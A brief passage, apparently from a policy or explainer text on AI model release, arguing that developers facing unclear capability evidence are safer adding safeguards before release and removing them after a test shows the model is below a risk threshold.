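If the evidence is still unclear when the model is ready for release, the developer can add the safeguards, run the missing test, and remove the safeguards if the test shows that the model is below the threshold. Releasing the model without safeguards and testing it afterward is riskier, because removing a safeguard is much easier than undoing the harm from a model that was more capable than the study suggested.
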